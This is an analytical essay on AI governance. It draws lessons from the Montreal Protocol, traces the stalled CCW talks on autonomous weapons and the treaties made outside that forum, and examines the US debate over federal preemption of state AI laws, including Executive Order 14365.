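The history of the ozone layer is the best answer to Dickinson's worry that lawmakers cannot correct an early guess. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Producers said the theory was unproven. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in a 1975 advertisement to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health. It largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely.

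In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but nobody had established its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They agreed on a fairly modest first step, freezing the use of the main CFCs and then halving it by the end of the 1990s. The United States had wanted far deeper cuts, and the European Community had wanted little more than a freeze. The original terms would not have saved the ozone layer, because chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept rising.

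The ozone treaty worked because governments had also agreed on how to tighten it. Expert panels had to review the science and the available technology at least every four years. Members could then deepen the cuts by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote, and the decision would bind all of them without a new treaty. In practice they have decided by consensus, but a government gains little from holding out when the others can outvote it. In the Whaling Commission, by contrast, a government can exempt itself from a new limit by objecting. Talks on autonomous weapons have no fallback vote, so any state can block agreement.

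Stronger evidence came within months, when a panel organised by NASA reported on 15 March 1988 that ozone was also declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Three American senators had just reminded DuPont of its 1975 promise, and the company had refused to act on it. Nine days after the report, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. Adding new chemicals still required a formal amendment that each country had to ratify, but members could speed up existing cuts without ratification.

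Trade rules made it costly to stay outside the treaty. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members and were to restrict imports of products containing them, which threatened any non-member that exported refrigerators. South Korea joined in 1992. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund helped pay to convert their factories. This was also a postponement, but it had a fixed end and funding for the work in the meantime. Those countries had almost entirely stopped using CFCs by 2010.

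Producers could also profit from the rule. Substitutes sold for more than CFCs, and few companies had the expertise to make them, so a phase-out moved customers towards the firms with the best laboratories. DuPont may not have changed sides for profit, since the new evidence and the threat of lawsuits also gave it reason to support a phase-out. But CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it could sell substitutes instead. Some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty again to cut those too.

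### What an AI rule could copy

The easiest feature to copy is a small first duty that starts on a fixed date. Incident reporting is a good candidate because it needs few technical standards and small firms can afford it. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models came closest to this pattern. They started on time, and most leading developers had signed the code before the Commission proposed the omnibus, although Meta had refused and xAI had accepted only its safety and security chapter. The early start probably made these duties harder to postpone than the high-risk ones.

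Legislators could also schedule expert reviews and give a regulator, such as the board that SB 1047 would have created, the power to act on them. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of scientists has prepared for governments since 2025, already reviews the evidence, but no government has to decide anything when it appears. Tying it to a scheduled vote would make it more like the ozone panels. This carries a risk for advocates, because whoever can adjust a rule can also loosen it. The ozone parties kept tightening their rules because each review brought worse news or cheaper substitutes.

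A large enough market can limit trade in AI with outsiders. The EU's AI Act already applies to any company that sells there, wherever it is based. But such limits are harder to enforce on openly released models, which anyone can download from abroad, than on physical goods such as refrigerators, which customs officers can stop.

Substitutes are the hardest part of the ozone case to reproduce. A bank can switch to a credit-scoring system that has passed an audit, and the firms that sell audited systems would then want the rule to stay. A developer that has to hold back its most powerful model has no such replacement, and unlike DuPont, it would be giving up the product most of its business depends on. The ozone case is therefore a much better model for rules about how companies build and test AI than for a rule requiring them to stop.

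## How can a few states block a treaty, and when does moving the talks elsewhere work?

Unlike the ozone treaty, the talks on autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention) have no fallback vote if states can't reach consensus. In November 2026 Russia used the lack of a vote to keep the word "negotiate" out of the plan for the next two years.

Forum shifting means moving a decision to a body, or a level of government, whose rules or members favour one's side. Advocates can use it to get around a veto, as campaigners did to ban landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Resisters also use it. In January 1997, while Canada was gathering governments for a landmine ban, the Clinton administration proposed negotiating one in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus. The Conference never began negotiations on mines.

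### How one objection becomes a veto

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework to which members add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, meaning the chair declares a text adopted if nobody objects. A government with mild doubts can stay silent, but a single objection blocks the text.

Under consensus, the text can be no stricter than what the most reluctant of the 128 parties would accept. If the parties decided by two-thirds votes instead, 86 of them could adopt a text over the others' objections, and blocking it would take 43 parties rather than one.

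States that want strict rules can veto a weak text too, but this gains them little unless they have somewhere better to go.

The veto extends to procedure. Magnus Løvold covers the talks in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) describes two CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, that ended in November 2026 without adopting an agenda. Russia had demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and that their session stop if any party reported a breach. It complained that the European Union, an observer, kept using its time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also objected.

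Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW began as an aspiration and became a requirement over time. Governments have a reason to accept this, since major military powers join arms talks partly because they can't be outvoted there, and a power that loses a vote can refuse to ratify the result.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

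Campaign groups formed a coalition against "killer robots" in 2013, and CCW members held their first informal meeting on the subject in May 2014. A formal expert group began work in 2017. In 2019 it agreed on eleven non-binding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that humans stay responsible for using them. Delegations then disagreed about what to do next, with proposals ranging from a binding instrument to no further legal measures, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

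In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as the group's chair recalled in a United Nations (2026) transcript. This wording let the group work on a text without settling whether it would be binding. Within a year, Laura Varella, who follows the talks for a women's peace organisation, complained of "minority rule" in her editorial *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (2024).

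Meanwhile, Austria and other supporters of a treaty went to the UN General Assembly, where all 193 UN members can vote. The Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, in 2023, and passed others with the same title in 2024 and 2025. The table's 2026 entry is the 29 October vote in the First Committee, where all members vote on disarmament texts before they go to the full Assembly.

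| Year | Yes | No | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report from the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | CCW to finish its draft elements, with later negotiations in view |
| 2026 (committee) | 163 | 5 | 9 | CCW to move on to negotiations |

Support held steady while the requests grew more demanding, but the opposition became more powerful. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions. In 2026 it voted no, along with Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028* (2026). Israel, China and India had abstained in 2024, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

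The Assembly could have ordered treaty negotiations in 2024, since the resolution's supporters had far more votes than they needed. Human Rights Watch (2024) says it didn't because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed negotiations. The sponsors apparently preferred a large majority for a mild text to a smaller one for a strong text. They did get consultations in 2025 that were open to every country. Stop Killer Robots, in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, welcomed this as a first, because more than sixty UN members don't belong to the CCW.

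By September 2025, 42 states, including France and Germany, had declared the expert group's draft ready to negotiate, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* by Article 36, a British campaign group. Article 36 considered a Russian or American veto close to likely. At the experts' last session a year later, Russia and the United States proposed late changes and deletions, according to diplomats cited in Le Poidevin (2026), *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The United States formally asked at least six governments for support. The group adopted a report, which Human Rights Watch (2026) called "significantly watered down", though a record number of states now backed negotiations.

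### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with two proposals for a negotiating mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The United States then proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

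Delegates got around Russia's procedural veto by meeting informally. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by Thursday evening, every operative part of Schialer's text was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed language. On Friday afternoon a new draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone there could explain. Overnight that became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

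At about two in the morning, the majority stopped trying to settle the instrument's legal force and asked only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both were gone by half past three. An hour later the parties announced that they would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with an expert group reporting back in 2028.

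Treaty supporters conceded one point after another in return for a process with no commitment to any outcome. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they did so because they feared leaving with nothing (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Russia did not share that fear, because it would have been satisfied with no agreement. Stop Killer Robots had urged governments beforehand to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol.

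Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). She is right that the talks survived, and the instrument could still be binding. But hesitant governments now have a respectable reason to do nothing elsewhere until 2028.

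### What each side wants

The United States holds that the laws of war already govern these weapons, and it prefers guidelines to a treaty. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that the American position had hardened over the previous six months and that Russia, India and Turkey supported it. American officials have also argued for years that autonomy can make attacks more precise and so spare civilians.

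Russia says much the same about existing law. It has also objected to moving the subject out of the CCW, the one forum where it can be sure of blocking a treaty. According to Løvold, Russia's chief delegate reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

Israel, which exports advanced drones and missiles, has likewise argued that current law is enough and that better technology can reduce civilian harm. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey resisted binding rules too. Turkey had already said at the September session, according to a United Nations transcript, that nothing in the experts' report should limit legitimate research or require anyone to share source code.

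China's position is less clear. It said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but a paper it submitted in 2022 defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly. Among other criteria, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once launched and able to learn beyond what its makers expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would leave China free to develop nearly any autonomous weapon its forces might use.

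About 130 countries support a treaty, according to a count Løvold cites. Many of them favour the International Committee of the Red Cross's approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably and regulate the rest. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser there, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses "a moral red line", however good the technology becomes. She also argued that commanders must remain accountable, since nobody can hold a machine responsible for a war crime. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute fears that criminals and armed groups will get such weapons, because some are easy to buy or build.

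The resisting states' best argument is that autonomous weapons are hard to define. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and hardly anyone wants to ban those. A Ukrainian drone that can finish its attack after Russian jamming cuts its radio link may stop an armoured column that would otherwise get through. Verification is also difficult, because two drones that look identical may run different software. These problems make a treaty hard to write, but they don't explain a refusal to negotiate, since governments settle definitions by negotiating.

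### Three treaties made without the veto

Each of the three precedents began with a deadlock in a consensus forum. Once their sponsors had left it, they agreed on texts quickly.

| | Landmines (Ottawa process) | Cluster munitions (Oslo process) | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old forum | CCW | CCW | Conference on Disarmament; reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Leading states | Canada, Austria, Norway, South Africa | Norway, Ireland, Austria, New Zealand | Austria, Mexico, Brazil, South Africa |
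| New process launched | October 1996 | February 2007 | December 2016 |
| Text adopted | September 1997 | May 2008 | July 2017 |
| Main absentees | US, Russia, China, India | US, Russia, China, India, Israel | All nine nuclear-armed states |

#### Landmines

CCW members spent 1995 and 1996 revising their protocol on mines. The revised protocol still allowed anti-personnel mines that soldiers could detect or that were built to destroy themselves, and it gave governments up to nine years to comply with parts of it. It fell far short of the ban that campaigners had by then persuaded many governments to support.

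In October 1996 Canada hosted a meeting of sympathetic governments in Ottawa. At the end, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria wrote the drafts. At the final talks in Oslo, the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so the United States had no veto. It asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

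Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The number of countries producing them fell from over fifty to about a dozen, and legal trade almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants dropped from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, although some wars also ended during that period.

Several non-members also changed their behaviour. The United States has barely used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and China says it has cut its stock from 110 million to fewer than 5 million. The treaty was not the only cause, because Congress had stopped American exports in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. Its influence also weakened in wartime. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022, and in 2024 the Biden administration sent American mines to Ukraine, which was a treaty member.

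#### Cluster munitions

In November 2006, the CCW's review conference declined to start negotiations on cluster munitions, and Norway immediately announced its own talks. The talks opened in Oslo the following February, when 46 governments promised to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. Only governments that endorsed that aim could take full part, which kept out those that wanted no treaty. After Britain changed sides, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin.

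The ban had some effect on American business. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, telling investors that the political environment made export approvals hard to get. But the Pentagon kept its stocks, and in 2023 President Biden sent cluster shells to Ukraine, where Russia had been using them since the start of its invasion.

In the CCW in November 2011, the United States, backed by Russia, China and India, proposed a weaker protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and permitted many newer ones. This time the advocates used the consensus rule to block the military powers. The talks collapsed when around fifty states, mostly members of the new treaty, refused to accept the protocol.

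Both sides had reasonable arguments. American officials said the protocol would have required them to scrap about two million of their own cluster munitions, which the Oslo treaty left in place. The protocol's opponents replied that governments would have used a second, weaker agreement to legitimise weapons that most of the world had just banned. They were able to refuse because they already had a treaty. In 2026 the supporters of rules on autonomous weapons had no such treaty, and they accepted the word "elaborate".

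#### Nuclear weapons

The Conference on Disarmament has not produced a treaty since the 1990s, and in 2015 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not agree on a final document at their five-yearly review. By then, Norway, Mexico and Austria had hosted conferences on how nuclear explosions would affect people. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to convene negotiations. That majority was enough to start talks, although it was far smaller than those won by the autonomous weapons resolutions, whose texts were much less bold.

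None of the nuclear-armed states attended the talks, and the Netherlands was the only NATO member that did. The treaty was adopted by 122 states, with only the Netherlands voting against. It came into force in 2021 and had 74 parties by September 2025. Some banks and pension funds cite it when they refuse to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of it, and China has been expanding its arsenal.

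Countries that stayed out of the treaties changed their behavior most on mines and least on nuclear weapons, probably mainly because nuclear weapons have more military value. Many governments whose companies had made and sold mines also joined the mine treaty, including Italy, once one of the largest exporters. Armies that wanted to keep using mines then had fewer places to buy them and more allies who objected. Nuclear powers make their own warheads and consider them essential to survival.

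### The withdrawals

No country had left the mine treaty before 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December of that year, Finland two weeks later and Poland in February 2026. Lithuania had also become the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty, in March 2025. Ukraine told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the mine treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and a member at war cannot leave until the war ends.

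The five states that left were only about 3 per cent of the mine treaty's members. But most of the others face no invasion that mines might help to stop, so their continued membership is weak evidence of the treaty's strength. The treaty did badly at keeping governments that had an urgent reason to want mines back. The main exception is Norway, which also borders Russia. It decided to stay, arguing that weakening the norm would endanger civilians long after the present threat had passed.

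The treaties still slowed the departures. A government had to argue publicly for leaving, get its parliament's consent and wait six months, and during that time its allies could try to persuade it to stay. A country following a voluntary guideline could have dropped it immediately.

The same fears affect votes on AI. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland abstained on the 2024 resolution about autonomous weapons, as did Ukraine. If these governments come to see autonomous drones as their best defence against a larger army, it will be hard to persuade them to join a treaty and even harder to keep them in it.

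### Stay, leave or go to the General Assembly?

SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, wrote that governments would have to extend, adapt or replace the existing process at the end of 2026. They agreed to extend it by two years, but their mandate does not stop any of them from starting another process.

The case for staying in the CCW is based on its blinding laser protocol. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had made them a standard weapon. The protocol binds the United States, Russia and China, the states whose participation matters most for autonomous weapons. A treaty made without them would not bind them. Diplomats who favour staying can also argue that a text with modest limits on American, Russian and Chinese drones might save more lives than a strict one that covers states like Austria and New Zealand.

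That argument is unpersuasive because modest limits are not on offer. Few people in any army defended blinding lasers, whereas the major powers now regard autonomy as central to future wars. The CCW adopted its last protocol in 2003. In Geneva, Russia refused the words "prohibitions and restrictions" even in a text without any settled legal force, which suggests that further concessions will not win its agreement.

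A separate treaty modeled on the Ottawa mine treaty could be ready within a year or two. Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, has asked Norway to prepare such a process. The new treaty would give allies of the United States rules to insist on in joint operations, and could cut off some components and investment. But it would cover far fewer producers than the mine treaty did. The United States, China, Russia, Israel and Turkey are leading makers of military drones, and none is likely to join soon.

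The General Assembly is a middle option, because states that resist a treaty can take part but can't block it. In 1996 India prevented the Conference on Disarmament from adopting a ban on nuclear tests, so Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade. Five days later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China joined that treaty in 2020.

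The test ban also shows the limits of this route. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several, including the United States, China and India, never have. It was still useful, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out confirmed nuclear tests in the 25 years after the vote.

The 130 states that say they want an autonomous weapons treaty are enough for a two-thirds majority, which would take 129 votes if all 193 UN members voted yes or no. In practice some would abstain, which lowers the number required. But nobody knows how many of the 130 would defy Washington by voting to launch negotiations, since none of the resolutions so far would have launched them.

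The best course is probably to use both forums. If the seven sponsoring states started drafting a text for the General Assembly now, they would have it ready when the CCW experts report in 2028. They could then refuse a bad compromise, as the cluster munition states did in 2011. Russia might also be less inclined to obstruct if it expected others to write the rules without it. But small foreign ministries can rarely staff two sets of talks, and the United States may treat the second set as a reason to abandon the first.

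### Who should make international rules for the rest of AI?

The dispute over forums has spread beyond autonomous weapons. In 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one a year earlier. It said the text risked an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global governance regime, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That December the UN General Assembly also adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

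American officials also reject a UN role in civilian AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Opponents of a UN role can reasonably point out that most UN members have little technical expertise in advanced models, and that many are dictatorships that would like more control over what their citizens can read. Supporters answer that only the UN gives countries without a leading AI company an equal vote on a technology that will affect them all.

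Countries resisting norms on civilian AI are also much less isolated. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports a vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after both the United States and the European Union objected. Of the countries that voted yes or no, 58 per cent voted yes, compared with 97 per cent for the resolution on autonomous weapons a month earlier. A majority vote this divided can pass a resolution, but it is unlikely to produce a rule that the main AI powers would follow.

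The forums available for an AI agreement differ mainly in what a government can do if it disagrees:

| Forum | Decision rule | What one determined objector can do |
|---|---|---|
| CCW | Consensus, even on the agenda | Stop the text or the meeting |
| UN General Assembly | Majority; two thirds on important questions | Lose the vote and ignore the result |
| Separate treaty conference | Chosen by its organisers, often two thirds | Stay out and remain unbound |
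| G20 | Consensus on joint statements | Weaken the wording, or make the others go ahead without it |

Britain has chosen the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China, India and Russia. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

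The G20 has the right members, since most of the countries that host leading developers belong to it, but it cannot make law. Its leaders issue statements by consensus, so the American objection to global governance could reduce the compact to a few uncontroversial principles. The G20 applies consensus less strictly than the CCW, however. In November 2025, the other leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg even though the United States had boycotted the summit and opposed adopting one. Britain could do the same, or open the compact for signature so that one country's refusal would not stop others from joining, but an AI agreement without the United States would leave out most of the strongest models.

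The choice of forum also affects legislation in Britain. A parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to the magazine Business Quarter. Coordination has advantages for a country that hosts few of the leading companies. But if the bill has to wait for the compact, any large G20 member that drags out the talks will also delay a law that Parliament could pass by a simple majority.

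## Why do companies facing state AI laws seek one national law, and how have advocates responded?

Congress can override AI laws that American states have already passed, and many AI companies and investors want it to. This displacement of lower-level law by higher-level law is called preemption.

Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it overrides. If it doesn't, a court may still find that a state law conflicts with a federal one, for instance because nobody could obey both. A president cannot cancel a state law on their own.

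### One state rule under three kinds of federal law

Suppose one state requires AI developers to report a serious accident within 24 hours, another allows ten days, and the other 48 have no rule. Congress could set a national deadline of 72 hours as a ceiling, which forbids stricter state deadlines, or as a floor, which allows them. It could also pass a moratorium, which stops states from enforcing their rules but sets no national rule.

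| Federal law | The 24-hour rule | The ten-day rule | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 72 hours | Void | Void | Report within 72 hours everywhere |
| Floor of 72 hours | Survives | Gives way | Report within 24 hours in the first state and 72 hours elsewhere |
| Moratorium | Suspended | Suspended | Nothing |

The federal ceiling weakens protection in one state and improves it in the other 49. The federal floor improves protection in those 49 states without weakening it in the first, but companies then have two deadlines to meet. Somebody also has to decide which rule is stricter. If the state's 24-hour rule covered only accidents that injured someone, while the federal rule also covered the theft of a model, the state rule would be stricter on timing and the federal rule stricter on scope.

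### The case for one national rule

Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, he gave an example of conflicting state laws, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal data needed to do so. Schruers also warned that small firms might leave states where compliance cost too much.

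The chief economist of CCIA, a tech trade group, has estimated that federal preemption of state AI laws would be worth about \$600 billion to the federal government through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. About \$561 billion of it, or 94 per cent, is extra tax revenue that the economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, which is disputed.

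The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. That gives companies a lot of law to review, but most of these laws do not concern the safety of the most advanced models. For example, a ban on faked election videos does not make it more expensive to test a model for dangerous abilities.

The argument based on interstate commerce is stronger. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule about training affects people in Texas, who cannot vote in California. Courts are unlikely to strike down a state law for that reason alone. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs affected. Companies that object to one state setting national policy therefore have to persuade Congress.

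National security is another reason for a federal rule, at least for the worst risks, because federal agencies hold classified knowledge about biological and nuclear weapons that no state office has. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He wants states to keep authority over subjects such as child safety, deepfakes and fraud.

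### The case for state law

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", where legislators can try different rules before Congress chooses one. Much of the leading federal bill comes from state laws. California's SB 53 had already included the bill's published safety frameworks, incident reports and threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute. But the effects of these state experiments are hard to measure because people in every state use the same models. Comparing accidents in California and Texas would reveal little about whether SB 53 prevents them.

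Advocates also argue that states act faster than Congress. EFF, a digital rights group, argued in May 2025 that states had responded better than Congress to problems with AI, and that a ten-year freeze would stop them from reacting to new ones. State legislators later made the same argument from their experience with social media. In an open letter quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), they said they had spent years trying to repair harms after companies were left to write their own rules.

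The simplest argument for keeping state laws is that Congress has not imposed general safety duties on developers of the most advanced models, so removing the state duties now would leave only voluntary practice. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, proposed filling this gap with strong federal minimum standards that states could exceed.

### Why cigarette companies preferred state law to local law

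Tobacco companies similarly asked states to override local smoking laws. In the 1980s, towns and cities began restricting smoking in workplaces and restaurants, and the industry struggled to stop them. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, explained why in a 1995 interview with the medical journal *JAMA*. "We could never win at the local level", he said, because the health campaigners lived there and knew the council members. Lobbying states was more practical because a company could keep lobbyists permanently in each capital but could not send them to every town hall.

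The industry therefore supported state laws that restricted smoking mildly and barred towns from passing stricter rules. Florida passed an early one in 1985. By the late 1990s, about thirty states had preempted local action on at least one tobacco issue, such as indoor smoking, advertising or sales to minors. Legislators could present these laws as progress on health, and some health groups accepted preemption in exchange for a statewide rule.

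Congress had made a similar bargain in 1965. The law that put the first health warning on cigarette packets also barred states from requiring any other warning there, and for several years it kept the Federal Trade Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements. The commission had wanted the warning to mention death and cancer, but Congress chose one that mentioned neither.

In 1994, Philip Morris took the uniformity argument to voters in California. It backed a ballot measure with the official-sounding title "California Uniform Tobacco Control Act", which would have replaced stricter local ordinances with a weaker state standard. Health groups spent much of the campaign telling people who was paying for it. About 71 per cent of voters rejected the measure.

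Repealing preemption took much longer than preventing it. Campaigners, led by Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, came to treat it as a reason to oppose an otherwise good bill, and they used several routes to remove it:

- Delaware's legislature dropped it in 2002 as part of a strong statewide smoking ban.
- Illinois restored local authority in 2005. Chicago and many other places then passed ordinances, and a statewide ban took effect in 2008.
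- Nevada's voters approved a measure in 2006 that restricted smoking and let localities go further, and they rejected a weaker rival on the same ballot.
- South Carolina's Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that state law had never blocked local smoking bans.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 19 states that preempted local smoking rules in government offices, private workplaces or restaurants at the end of 2004, and 12 at the end of 2009. This substantial improvement came roughly two decades after the first state preemption law.

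Paul Mowery and colleagues (2012) found that states that preempted local smoking rules had fewer local ordinances and a smaller share of indoor workers with smoke-free workplaces. Smokers in those states were also less likely to support smoking restrictions. The researchers allowed for other differences between states, but tobacco-growing states were probably more likely to preempt, and their residents slower to change their minds, an effect that is hard to remove completely from such a comparison. The result about smokers' attitudes matters most for the study of norms because it suggests that a local fight over a rule helps persuade people of the norm behind it, and that preemption prevents the fight.

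The tobacco case carries over to AI only partly. A town's smoking ban applies only to bars in that town, whereas a state's rule for AI developers reaches the whole country. The argument for uniform rules is therefore less of a pretext in AI than it was for restaurants. But uniformity has the same tactical appeal, because a company can concentrate on one legislature. CCIA has had to fight bills state by state, sometimes unsuccessfully. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI law because of the "fragmented regulatory environment" the law would create, but he signed it.

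### The ten-year moratorium and the vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It contained no federal AI safety rules. To fit the Senate's rules for budget bills, Senator Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money.

Members of both parties opposed the ban. Forty state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators had written against it, and 17 Republican governors joined them in June. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists. She then decided the exceptions were too weak and moved to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July.

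The opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. Once the compromise collapsed, the moratorium was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to delete it. Many senators who voted with Blackburn were willing to support another form of preemption.

In November 2025, Republican leaders in the House tried again, proposing to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump supported them, writing that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Congressional leaders left the ban out of the final bill. A must-pass bill is useful to resisters because legislators can't easily vote against it over one clause, but its managers are also reluctant to keep a clause that might endanger it.

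### Executive Order 14365 and the agencies

After failing twice in Congress, the administration used powers it already had. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. In it, he told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. He also asked officials to draft a national law that would not override state child safety rules.

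Alan Butler, the director of the privacy group EPIC, argued within days of the order that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order couldn't do that. It could only threaten lawsuits and withhold money, but that can still be enough to change what a state does. Fiefia's Utah bill would have made AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. The White House called it unfixable, and he withdrew it early in 2026, though he plans to bring it back. Colorado, too, replaced its AI law while the Justice Department was backing xAI's lawsuit against it.

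ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. That spring, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a safety bill for the largest models.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". They have no legal force unless Congress enacts them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026), the technology industry and venture capitalists praised the recommendations, while legislators in the states with the leading AI laws objected.

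On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about the accuracy of AI, which offered a legal argument for overriding some state laws. The executive order had called for the FTC, which polices deception, to explain when a state law that makes a developer alter truthful answers would conflict with that work. Under the proposed statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

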